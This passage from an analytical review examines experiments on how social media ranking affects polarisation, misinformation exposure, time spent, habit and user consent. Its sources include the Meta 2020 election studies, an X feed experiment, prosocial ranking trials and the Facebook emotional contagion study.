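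The third study was about "echo chambers". In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured how much of what American users saw came from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. The median user got 50.4 per cent of their content from these like-minded sources and 14.7 per cent from sources on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, so extreme cases were less common than the term "echo chamber" suggests.

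The researchers then studied 23,377 volunteers. For half of them, they pushed posts from like-minded sources as far down the feed as they could without leaving some feeds nearly empty. The share of posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent. The share from the other side rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent, and posts from politically mixed sources made up most of the difference. Participants resisted the change a little by becoming more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

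None of the eight main political outcomes changed detectably. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any outcome. They also tested 272 effects within subgroups, such as strong partisans and people with poor digital skills, and found no reliable effect in any of them.

Together, the three experiments are strong evidence that a chronological or more varied feed would not calm American politics within three months. They are much weaker evidence about ranking's earlier effects, because the participants already used Facebook or Instagram when the experiments began.

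### Emergency measures in the comparison feed

The experiments compared each new feed with Facebook's feed at the time, which was not its usual one. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranking around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the report on the chronological feed had not mentioned these changes.

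The original study found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. This result may overstate how much Facebook's ranking generally protects people from misinformation. Using separate data from Meta on views of more than a thousand news outlets, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by around 24 per cent after the election, in a period that overlapped with the experiment. If the emergency measures caused all of that fall, then without them the ranked feed's advantage would shrink from 41 per cent to about 22 per cent. This estimate is rough, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the two periods did not match exactly.

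*Science* published the criticism in September 2024 with an editorial and a reply from the original researchers. The researchers had already acknowledged in their 2023 paper that a comparison with another ranking system might have produced different results. According to Courthouse News, Wagner, the project's observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly announced ranking changes at the time, but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

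The criticism weakens the finding about misinformation more than the finding about attitudes. People with the chronological feed saw far more untrustworthy content than the comparison group, yet their attitudes didn't change. If the comparison group had used Facebook's ordinary ranking, the difference in exposure would have been smaller and any effect through misinformation harder to find. But the experiment cannot rule out that ordinary ranking would have raised polarisation in ways that the emergency measures suppressed.

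A wider problem is that platforms, unlike researchers, don't register their plans in advance and can alter their ranking halfway through a study. The exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public. Bagchi and colleagues add that a company that knows it is being studied could change its ranking to look better, though they do not accuse Meta of doing so.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

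All three Meta experiments removed something users already had. If a ranked feed changes someone's politics in the first few months, removing it years later may not reverse the change. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both turning the ranked feed on and turning it off for X users in the summer of 2023.

X users could choose between For You, the ranked default, and Following, a chronological feed. The researchers, working independently of X, randomly assigned participants to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using Following, so some participants switched to the ranked feed, some switched to the chronological feed and the rest kept the one they had. The survey company YouGov recruited the participants, all active X users in the US, and 4,965 of them completed the final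 survey.

Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved political opinions to the right by 0.12, on an index combining all the questions about policies and current events. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25 per cent of those who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. The share with an unfavourable view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33 to 41 per cent. Party loyalty and affective polarisation did not change.

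Switching ranking off had no comparable effect, and no political measure moved by more than 0.04 standard deviations. A lack of participants can't explain this, since about three times as many people took part in this comparison as in the other.

To see what the ranking did to the feed, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts under each setting. These are the average shares of posts of each kind:

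| Type of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones by about two to one in both feeds. Ranking changed the sources of posts more than their political balance. News organisations lost more than half their share, while activists and entertainers gained. This may matter more for public discourse than the tilt to the right, because it changes where people learn about events.

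The researchers suggest that switching the ranked feed on and switching it off had different effects because the ranked feed introduces people to new accounts, which they then follow. These accounts still appear in the chronological feed after the user switches ranking off. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who switched to the ranked one followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed. The researchers estimated that the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

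In the two-state model, the user's state includes the list of accounts they follow as well as their state of mind. The list is easier to change than a conviction and lasts just as long. It also limits the value of an opt-out such as the one the DSA requires, because a user who leaves the ranked feed still follows the accounts they added on its recommendation.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Nobody in the experiment switched ranking on and then off again, so the researchers inferred persistence by comparing two different groups. Those who had chosen the chronological feed beforehand were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The difference between switching ranking on and switching it off remained after adjusting for such traits, but people who choose their own settings may also differ in ways that no survey recorded. Following new accounts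 also can't explain the whole shift in opinion. Only about 4% of people followed their first conservative account, and they would have had to change their views enormously to move the group's average by 0.12 standard deviations. Others may have added to the conservative accounts they already followed, and seven weeks of direct exposure probably caused much of the shift.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the ranking promoted whatever drew the most engagement, which in the US in 2023 happened to be more conservative. The same system could favour other politics at another time or place. Gauthier and colleagues also mention the preferences of the platform's owner as a possible influence. They cannot separate the two explanations with their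 data, but under either one, users who opened For You had not asked for a change in their views on Ukraine.

### Hostile posts and feelings towards the other side

Smitha Milli and colleagues studied which posts engagement ranking picks in an experiment on Twitter in early 2023, described in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They showed people posts from both the ranked and the chronological versions of their own feeds and asked about each post. Engagement ranking favoured political posts that expressed anger and hostility to the other side, and people said these posts made them feel worse about their opponents. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues summarise another of the experiment's findings, that users felt angry or sad when they read the political tweets Twitter recommended to them.

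People did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose. When Milli and colleagues instead ranked posts by stated preference, angry and hostile posts became less common. But people tend to say they want posts from their own side, so the new ranking risked narrowing what they saw.

The experiment is direct evidence of a gap between what people react to and what they want. However, it measured how people felt about posts as they read them, and those momentary feelings may not turn into political attitudes.

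*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such posts have slightly longer-lasting effects. *Science* published a later version in November 2025. In summer 2024 the researchers recruited 1,256 American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and whose For You feeds were at least 5 per cent political. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which checked the political posts for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

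The extension did not change the feeds for the first three days, then changed some of them for the next seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of the treatment group. In the other, with 529, it added hostile posts that agreed with the user's own politics. In each experiment, a control group kept its original feed.

The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 0.2 degrees to between 4 and 5, so the true effects could be trivial or twice as large as reported. While scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts were also 5 points less angry and nearly 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale. Seeing more had the opposite effect.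 These differences in mood had faded by the final survey.

Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91 per cent in one experiment and rose by only 23 per cent in the other, yet the effects on warmth were about the same size. The intervals are so wide that this similarity may be chance, but it would also fit a pattern in which a few extra hostile posts cause most of the harm.

Almost three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. That helps the experiment, because people who can't tell what a study has done to them are less likely to give the answers they think the researchers want. It is less reassuring about consent, because the change in ranking altered how people felt about their political opponents and most of them could not tell that anything had happened to the feed, even though they had at least agreed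 to take part in a study.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, and suggest that a platform could reduce hostile posts with little loss of engagement. The experiment was too small to establish this. The repost rate among people who saw more hostile posts was 1.07 per cent, about twice the control group's 0.52 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

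The experiment also doesn't show that X's own ranking promotes hostile posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. On these figures, a ranker based on engagement would spread hostile posts mainly because they are political. Milli and colleagues, however, compared the ranked and chronological feeds directly and found that ranking favoured hostile posts in particular.

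### Rankings designed to reduce hostility

Stray and colleagues ran the largest test of alternatives so far, from September 2024 to February 2025. They used a browser extension to change the feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time, for 9,386 people in the US. They chose two of the five new rankings themselves and took the other three from a competition among researchers:

- The first moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
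- The second did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- The fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected average voters of both parties to find valuable.
- The fifth added news on subjects that interested the user, from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

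Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. The second and fifth rankings each had a significant effect, reducing polarisation by 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations. The estimates for the other three were also reductions, but not significant ones.

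The researchers compare the change of 1.5 degrees with the rise in polarisation in the US, which has been about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. The change is therefore equal to about two and a half years of polarisation. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison can make a small effect sound large, because few people would notice a change of 1.5 degrees in themselves on a 100-degree scale.

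The result should also be read with some caution because the researchers examined ten main outcomes. If no ranking had any effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would still produce at least one false alarm about 40 per cent of the time. A false alarm is less likely here because the results were consistent across all five rankings and with the earlier experiment on hostile posts. The rankings had no detectable effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other side or well-being. Even adding news to feeds did not improve people's knowledge of the news.

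The effects on use were tiny and mixed. People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook, 12 seconds less on Reddit and 19 seconds more on X. The increase on X casts doubt on the assumption that every platform's ranking already gets as much of people's time as it can. So does Facebook's experiment with borderline nudity in videos, in which showing less of it raised interactions.

But users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations overall. The decline was largest for the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these rankings may have removed posts people valued, or that news and surprising views are less pleasant. A ranking can therefore improve relations between parties while giving people a feed they like less. A platform that imposed such a ranking on everyone would also be changing their political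 feelings without explicit consent, even if its goal was better than earning advertising revenue.

The trial could change feeds only on desktop computers, but most people use social media mainly on phones, so it probably understates the effects. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 completed the final survey. Similar numbers left each group, which helps keep the groups comparable, but people willing to keep a research extension for months may not be typical users.

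In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, a 2026 experiment led from Copenhagen, Jason Burton, Stefan Herzog and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen used their own miniature platform instead of a live feed, which gave them more control. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, first voted on 72 short arguments about six topics. Another 1,000 people then gave their beliefs on the same topics, read feeds of three posts each and gave their beliefs again.

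The experiment compared five ways of choosing the three posts. One picked posts at random, one picked those with the most reactions of any kind, and a personalised one picked those that the reader's own political side had approved of. "Bridging-based" ranking picked posts that both liberals and conservatives had approved of. "Intelligence-based" ranking picked posts that the researchers expected to make the group's beliefs more accurate.

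Personalised engagement ranking produced the most polarised and least accurate beliefs of the five rankings, yet readers rated its posts as more insightful. People's satisfaction with a feed is therefore a poor guide to whether it informs them, which is a problem for rankings based on stated preference as well as those based on clicks. Bridging increased agreement on some topics, and intelligence-based ranking improved accuracy mainly on topics with a factual answer. Neither was better in every situation, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026).

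These findings are about immediate reactions to three posts by strangers, so they can't show what a year of such rankings would do on a real platform, where users can leave. But the experimental design does separate the effect of the choice of posts from the other differences between real feeds.

### Why the results differ

The experiments on live feeds that followed people for at least a week agree more than their headlines suggest:

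| Experiment | Platform and year | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranking off | 3 months | None detected |
| *Reshares on social media amplify political news* | Facebook, 2020 | No reshared posts | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | A third fewer like-minded posts | 3 months | None detected |
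| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Ranking on or off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Hostile posts down or up | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | Five new rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees narrower |

Affective polarisation changed when researchers raised or lowered hostile posts, or gave more room to constructive posts and credible news. It did not change when they switched between ranked and chronological order, removed reshared posts or pushed down posts from like-minded sources. A likely reason is that some experiments changed exposure to hostile posts much more than others. The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources removed only about one uncivil post a day from the average feed, because there were few to begin with. The X experiment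 pushed down 85 hostile posts a day on average, or 22 for the median user. The two studies defined such posts differently, but that hardly explains so wide a gap. Politics made up about 7 per cent of what the median American saw on Facebook in 2020 and about a third of what the X participants saw.

Reordering a whole feed changes several things at once, and their effects may cancel out. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained fewer insults but more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources.

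The X study found political effects and the Meta studies did not, and the first explanation people give is often that switching an algorithmic feed on differs from switching it off. This explains the results for policy opinions, which changed on X only when the feed was switched on. It doesn't explain the results for affective polarisation, which didn't change on X in either case. Removing hostile posts did make people feel warmer towards the other party, so removing content can have an effect, depending on what is removed.

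Results can also depend on which outcome an experiment measures. Most Americans had settled their feelings about the parties long before 2023. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that opinions on current events, such as a new criminal investigation, are easier to move. An experiment that measures only feelings about the parties could miss a shift in what people think about the news.

Some of the disagreement is statistical. The chronological-feed study of 2020 was large enough to detect effects on affective polarisation of about 0.032 standard deviations or more. The prosocial rankings had an effect of 0.027, so the earlier study could easily have missed one that size. Nyhan and colleagues could detect effects of 0.019, so they would probably have found one of 0.027. Headlines reporting "no effect" and "an effect" may therefore describe results of almost the same size.

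The length of the experiments explains less of the difference in their results than one might expect, since the seven-day experiment found an effect and the three-month ones did not. But no experiment has lasted years, and none has followed people from their first day on a platform. The platforms and periods also differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Facebook had emergency measures in place during the 2020 presidential election, while X was under a new owner in 2023, when there was no election.

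### Effects on whole networks

Every live experiment in the table changed the feeds of a small number of people on platforms with many millions of users. This leaves out whatever would happen if everybody's feed changed. Let T be 1 if a person's own feed has changed and 0 if it hasn't, and let p be the share of all users whose feeds have changed. A simple model of that person's polarisation is then:

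polarisation = baseline + a × T + b × p

Here a is the effect of changing a person's own feed, b is the effect of changing everyone else's, and p is the share of feeds changed. During an experiment, p is close to zero, and it is the same for the treatment and control groups because they use the same platform. Subtracting one group's average from the other's therefore leaves only a. If the company changed every feed, the effect would be a + b.

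Suppose an experiment finds that a is −0.03. The result would be the same whether b is zero or −0.3, but changing every feed would reduce polarisation by only 0.03 standard deviations in the first case and by 0.33, eleven times as much, in the second.

There are good reasons to think b is not zero. People whose feeds contain fewer hostile posts may write fewer themselves, and their friends would then see fewer. Politicians and journalists would also have less reason to write in anger if anger no longer spread. Stray and colleagues expect both effects to make their rankings work better at full scale, and cite experiments in which less polarised users shared less polarising content. But the sign of b is uncertain, because a ranking that calms most users could also send the angriest ones, and the politicians who court them, to another platform.

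Spillovers also affect the chronological experiments. Iyer notes that participants with a chronological feed still saw posts by friends whose own feeds were ranked, so ranking still influenced what they read. Some also moved part of their time to TikTok and YouTube, which have their own recommender systems. The experiments therefore measured the effect of removing ranking from one person's feed while other users and platforms kept it.

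*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) concludes that randomised trials suit the study of outcomes in separate individuals but are a poor way to establish what causes polarisation in a whole society. This is true of trials that randomise individuals, but a trial can instead randomise whole groups, for example by changing the feeds of everyone in some towns or large clusters of friends but not others. The results in the treated groups would include many of the reactions between people that make up b. Such trials are less precise, because a hundred towns provide far fewer independent comparisons than 20,000 people. Some influence would also still spread between groups.

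Outside researchers can't run these experiments with a browser extension that a few thousand volunteers install. Platforms could run them, although most of the people affected would not have volunteered. Companies already change the feeds of people who haven't volunteered whenever they adjust a ranking weight.

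## Experiments and surveys on time spent, habit and consent

When a company adjusts a ranking weight, one of the first things it checks is how long people stay. Longer sessions are good for users only if they want to spend the time, and records of behaviour can't show whether they do. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a session can get longer because the content is more rewarding or because it is harder to put down. Economists have looked for better evidence by paying people to use their phones less, offering them ways to limit their own use, and asking what they would pay to be rid of a platform. Nearly all of these experiments test the whole app, including its messages and notifications, rather than the ranking alone.

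### Payments and self-set limits

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) treats addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using an app today makes people want to use it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means that people use the app more than they would have chosen in advance. A habit alone can be harmless, as with reading or exercise.

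In 2020, researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and asked them to install an app that recorded screen time. They studied use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so the results cover more than social media but exclude TikTok.

To test for habit formation, they paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour of use it cut over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less.

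Participants predicted this lasting effect quite accurately but hardly acted on it. They knew about the payments three weeks ahead, so anyone planning around their habits would have cut down early to make the paid weeks easier. The early reduction was only 12 per cent of what the economists' model predicts for people who plan this way.

To test for self-control problems, the researchers let some participants set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. When someone reached a limit, the phone closed the app. Some people could extend the limit at once, some had to wait up to 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. Nobody was paid to set limits, yet 78 per cent of participants set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20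 for three weeks' access to the tool. This is better evidence of self-control problems than survey complaints, because people who are content with their use have no reason to pay for limits on it.

The 22 minutes may understate the problem, since overuse today also builds the habit that leads to overuse later. A simplified version of the calculation treats habit as a stock that use tops up and time wears down:

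use = base + η × habit

next period's habit = ρ × (habit + use)

Each period lasts three weeks. Reductions of 56, 19 and 12 minutes fit these equations if ρ is about 0.29 and η about 1.16. With these values, a permanent change in use grows to about 1.9 times its initial size, so 22 minutes becomes 42. The economists' full model, which also allows for limited foresight, gives 48 minutes a day, the basis for their headline estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use.

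The 22 minutes was measured, while the 48 depends on assumptions about how habits build and fade. If habit amplifies overuse, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues think some participants lost motivation. They also helped participants set limits that matched their own ideal screen time, and expect that the tool would have reduced use less without this help. However, their estimate rises when they weight the sample to resemble the US population.

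Participants also varied widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a summary for policymakers, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent did not want to change how long they spent on their phones.

People can overuse a product and still be glad it exists. Overuse in the US costs about $20 billion a year, according to the summary, while estimates of the yearly benefit to users of a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

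Neither treatment changed anyone's feed, so the experiment can't show how much of the overuse comes from ranking. The summary offers a useful test for any feature that increases use, which is close to asking whether people would have consented to it. A feature is merely engaging if people choosing in advance would want it, and addictive if they would rather not have it but use it anyway.

### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

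One of the 2020 election experiments also paid people to leave the platforms temporarily. The participants were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27 per cent received $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to do so for only the first of those weeks. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away, among people who all knew they were in a deactivation study.

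Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, asked people how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. An index of the three improved by 0.060 standard deviations for those who deactivated Facebook and 0.041 for those who deactivated Instagram. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

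These effects are small. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the change is roughly equivalent to 3.8 per cent of people saying they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. The payments in *Digital Addiction* raised it by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. Happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

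People spent most of the time they saved on other apps. Leaving Facebook freed 37 minutes a day, but total time on mobile apps fell by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day and had no detectable effect on the total. The experiment therefore mostly compares using Facebook or Instagram with using other apps, some of which also rank their feeds. Giving up ranked feeds altogether might have a larger or different effect.

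The participants were also unusual. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people Meta invited completed the study, and anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave could not take part. This probably excluded many of the people who get most out of the platforms. (Meta's own deactivation research later surfaced in litigation.)

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) found that people who left Facebook did worse by 0.098 standard deviations at telling recent events from invented ones. Fewer of them knew, for example, that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. They may also have become slightly better at recognising misinformation, by 0.042 standard deviations, but this result was not significant after correction. The two differences partly cancelled out, and an overall index of political knowledge did not change significantly.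 People who left either platform also took part in politics less, mostly because they posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions.

After the payments ended, the people who had been away for six weeks spent 23 per cent less time on Facebook and 15 per cent less on Instagram than the control groups, through the end of December. This fits the evidence on habit. It could also mean they had found they didn't miss the platform much, in which case their earlier use came partly from misjudging what they would enjoy.

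### Why the results don't settle the question for minors

All of these participants were adults. The effects in *Digital Addiction* were similar among people under 30, but that group's average age was 24, so the result is weak evidence about 14-year-olds. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song suspect that self-control problems are larger in adolescence, although younger users may also benefit more from social media. They add that adolescents may not have settled views about how much use is good for them. If so, comparing what people do with what they would have chosen in advance is a poor test for minors.

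The deactivation study's closest evidence on them comes from women aged 18 to 24, whose emotional state improved by 0.111 standard deviations when they left Instagram. That is nearly three times the average effect, and it matches a common worry about the platform. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the differences between the four age and sex groups could be due to chance (p = 0.062).

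Sachs, De Neve and colleagues (2026), in *World Happiness Report 2026*, warn that heavy social media users are in danger, above all in Western Europe and the English-speaking world. Comparing heavy and light users is a weak way to test whether social media causes harm, because unhappy people may go online more. The deactivation researchers applied the standard non-experimental methods to their own data and got answers that were wrong in unpredictable directions.

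### Paying for everyone to leave

A self-control problem is a conflict between a person's present and future selves. People can also be stuck with a platform because of one another. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students, using three questions about TikTok or Instagram:

1. How much would you need to be paid to deactivate your account for four weeks while everyone else stays?
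2. How much would you need if all the other participating students at your university had been asked to deactivate too?
3. Would you pay, or need to be paid, to have all participating students deactivate, yourself included?

The answers could affect what students were actually offered, which gave them a reason to be truthful. These are the average values that current users put on the app, where a minus sign means they would pay for it to go:

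| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping my account while others keep theirs | $55 | $47 |
| Keeping my account when others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| All of us keeping the app instead of all leaving | −$24 | −$6 |

The first row is the usual measure of what a product is worth to its users. By that measure both apps are valuable, but it compares using the app with being the only one without it. Bursztyn and colleagues separate the two:

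value of having the app now = value of the app existing − value of being left out

On average, being without TikTok while the other students have it is $79 worse over four weeks than nobody at the university having it ($55 = −$24 − (−$79)). For Instagram, the figure is $53. Most of what users would lose by leaving alone comes from everyone else still being there.

Another explanation is that students dislike technology companies, or dislike seeing other people on their phones. To check, the researchers asked about map apps, which students valued whether they were giving them up alone or together. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) add that fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wished would go away. In an experiment reported in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues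 (2025) found that people valued other social apps much more when a ban would remove everybody from TikTok than when they alone would leave. This also suggests that much of an app's value depends on where everyone else is.

The exact amounts are less reliable. Only about half of those who started the surveys agreed to join the deactivation study. The mass deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45 per cent, and those who thought it likelier were more willing to pay for the deactivation. The answers also conflict with those to a simpler question. Sixty per cent of TikTok users would pay for the collective deactivation, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Among Instagram users, 46 per cent would pay and 57 per cent would prefer a world without the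 app. The questions differ, since one is about a month without the app on campus and the other about a world without it, but the mismatch makes it hard to say which platform is the worse trap.

These amounts also roughly indicate how much people lose by refusing a platform's terms when everyone else has accepted them. However, the trap doesn't depend on ranking, so a chronological Instagram could create it too. A company could also make it worse by making non-users feel more excluded.

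### A sleep reminder that kept people up

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, report an experiment that changed only the app's ranking. It ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of up to about 30 seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10 per cent of its registered users to a treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a fixed bonus to the clips' ranking scores for each of these users until that user had received a clip.

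The researchers analysed 200,000 users, half of them from the treatment group. About 18 per cent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. During that week, the treatment group's late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Its total use remained about 1 per cent higher for six more weeks, and its late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

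Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched. Because it rarely showed them any, it had little data on their interest in such videos. Those users reacted to the reminders, and the system learned from their reactions and adjusted their feeds.

Treated users' feeds changed, and the change lasted after the bonus ended. Over the next eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in their recommendations was 3.9 per cent higher than in the control group's, while the shares of current affairs and books were 1.3 and 2.4 per cent lower. Topics that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment tended to gain most. Time spent on live streams, which the feed's ranking doesn't control, stayed the same, so the campaign probably hadn't just made people like the app more.

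Other parts of the explanation are less well supported. The share of celebrity entertainment was only 0.6 per cent higher after the campaign, a much smaller rise than for games. The theory also predicts the largest changes for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Persistence alone doesn't show that the system learned anything about celebrities, since *Digital Addiction* found that changes in use can last for weeks through habit. The ranking also depends on the time of day, so people who had got used to staying up later might have received a different mix anyway.

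Even so, this is direct evidence of the loop between behaviour and ranking. Because assignment was random, the later differences in what people did, and then in what the system recommended, can be attributed to the campaign. On any of these explanations, the later feeds differed because people had behaved differently. A conventional one-week test would have missed most of this.

The researchers describe the new feeds as better matched to what users wanted. They measured only behaviour, so they can't tell whether people were glad to find more to watch at 3 a.m. or regretted it the next morning. The campaign failed at the platform's stated aim of helping people sleep.

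### Terms of service as consent to an experiment

The best-known dispute about consent to a ranking experiment concerns a study with a much smaller effect. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), by Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, describes a test that Facebook ran on 689,003 users for one week in January 2012. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. For some users, each positive post by a friend had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out when the feed loaded. For others, the same applied to negative posts. Control groups had posts left out at random.

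People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. The study measured word use rather than mood, so people may just have matched the tone of what they read.

The paper said that users had accepted Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts, "constituting informed consent for this research". Forbes then reported that Facebook had added research to the policy only four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data. *PNAS*, which published the paper, later issued an expression of concern, noting that a private company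 did not have to follow the federal rules on human research, but that the study might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out.

Defenders of the experiment pointed out that Facebook altered its ranking all the time without asking anyone, and that an experiment at least measures the effects of a change. It would indeed be odd to object only when a company studies the effects of its choices, but this does not show that users had consented. If accepting general terms is not enough for a one-week test with a tiny effect, it hardly seems enough for years of ordinary ranking, whose effects may be larger.

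### What users know and what they choose

Informed consent requires people to know that a platform is selecting the posts they see, and many have not known. When Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users for a study published in 2015, more than half were unaware that the feed was filtered. Some had blamed their friends when posts did not appear. In a 2018 survey by the Pew Research Center, 53 per cent of American adults on Facebook said they did not understand why certain posts were in their feed. In a survey reported by Anne-Britt Gran, Peter Booth and Taina Bucher in 2021, about six in ten Norwegians said they had little or no awareness of algorithms.

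These figures are old, and awareness has probably risen since TikTok made the ranked feed familiar. But viewers can know that software picks their videos without knowing what it is optimised for or how it affects them. When Piccardi and colleagues changed how many hostile posts people saw on X, almost three-quarters noticed no effect on their experience.

Few figures exist on how many people choose a feed without personalised ranking. The two DSA articles on recommender systems require platforms to offer options but not to publish how many people use them. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, about a quarter of the X users were already on the chronological feed when they enrolled. That is a large share for a non-default setting, but X puts it in a tab beside the ranked feed, and the participants were active users who had agreed to take part in research. The figure can't be applied to YouTube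 or other platforms where the alternative is harder to find.

The three-quarters who stayed with the ranked feed may have preferred it, not known about the other tab or never tried it, so their staying does not establish consent. The same doubt would apply if the default were reversed. Some people who would enjoy a ranked feed would stay on a chronological one out of inertia, and critics could not fairly count them as objectors.

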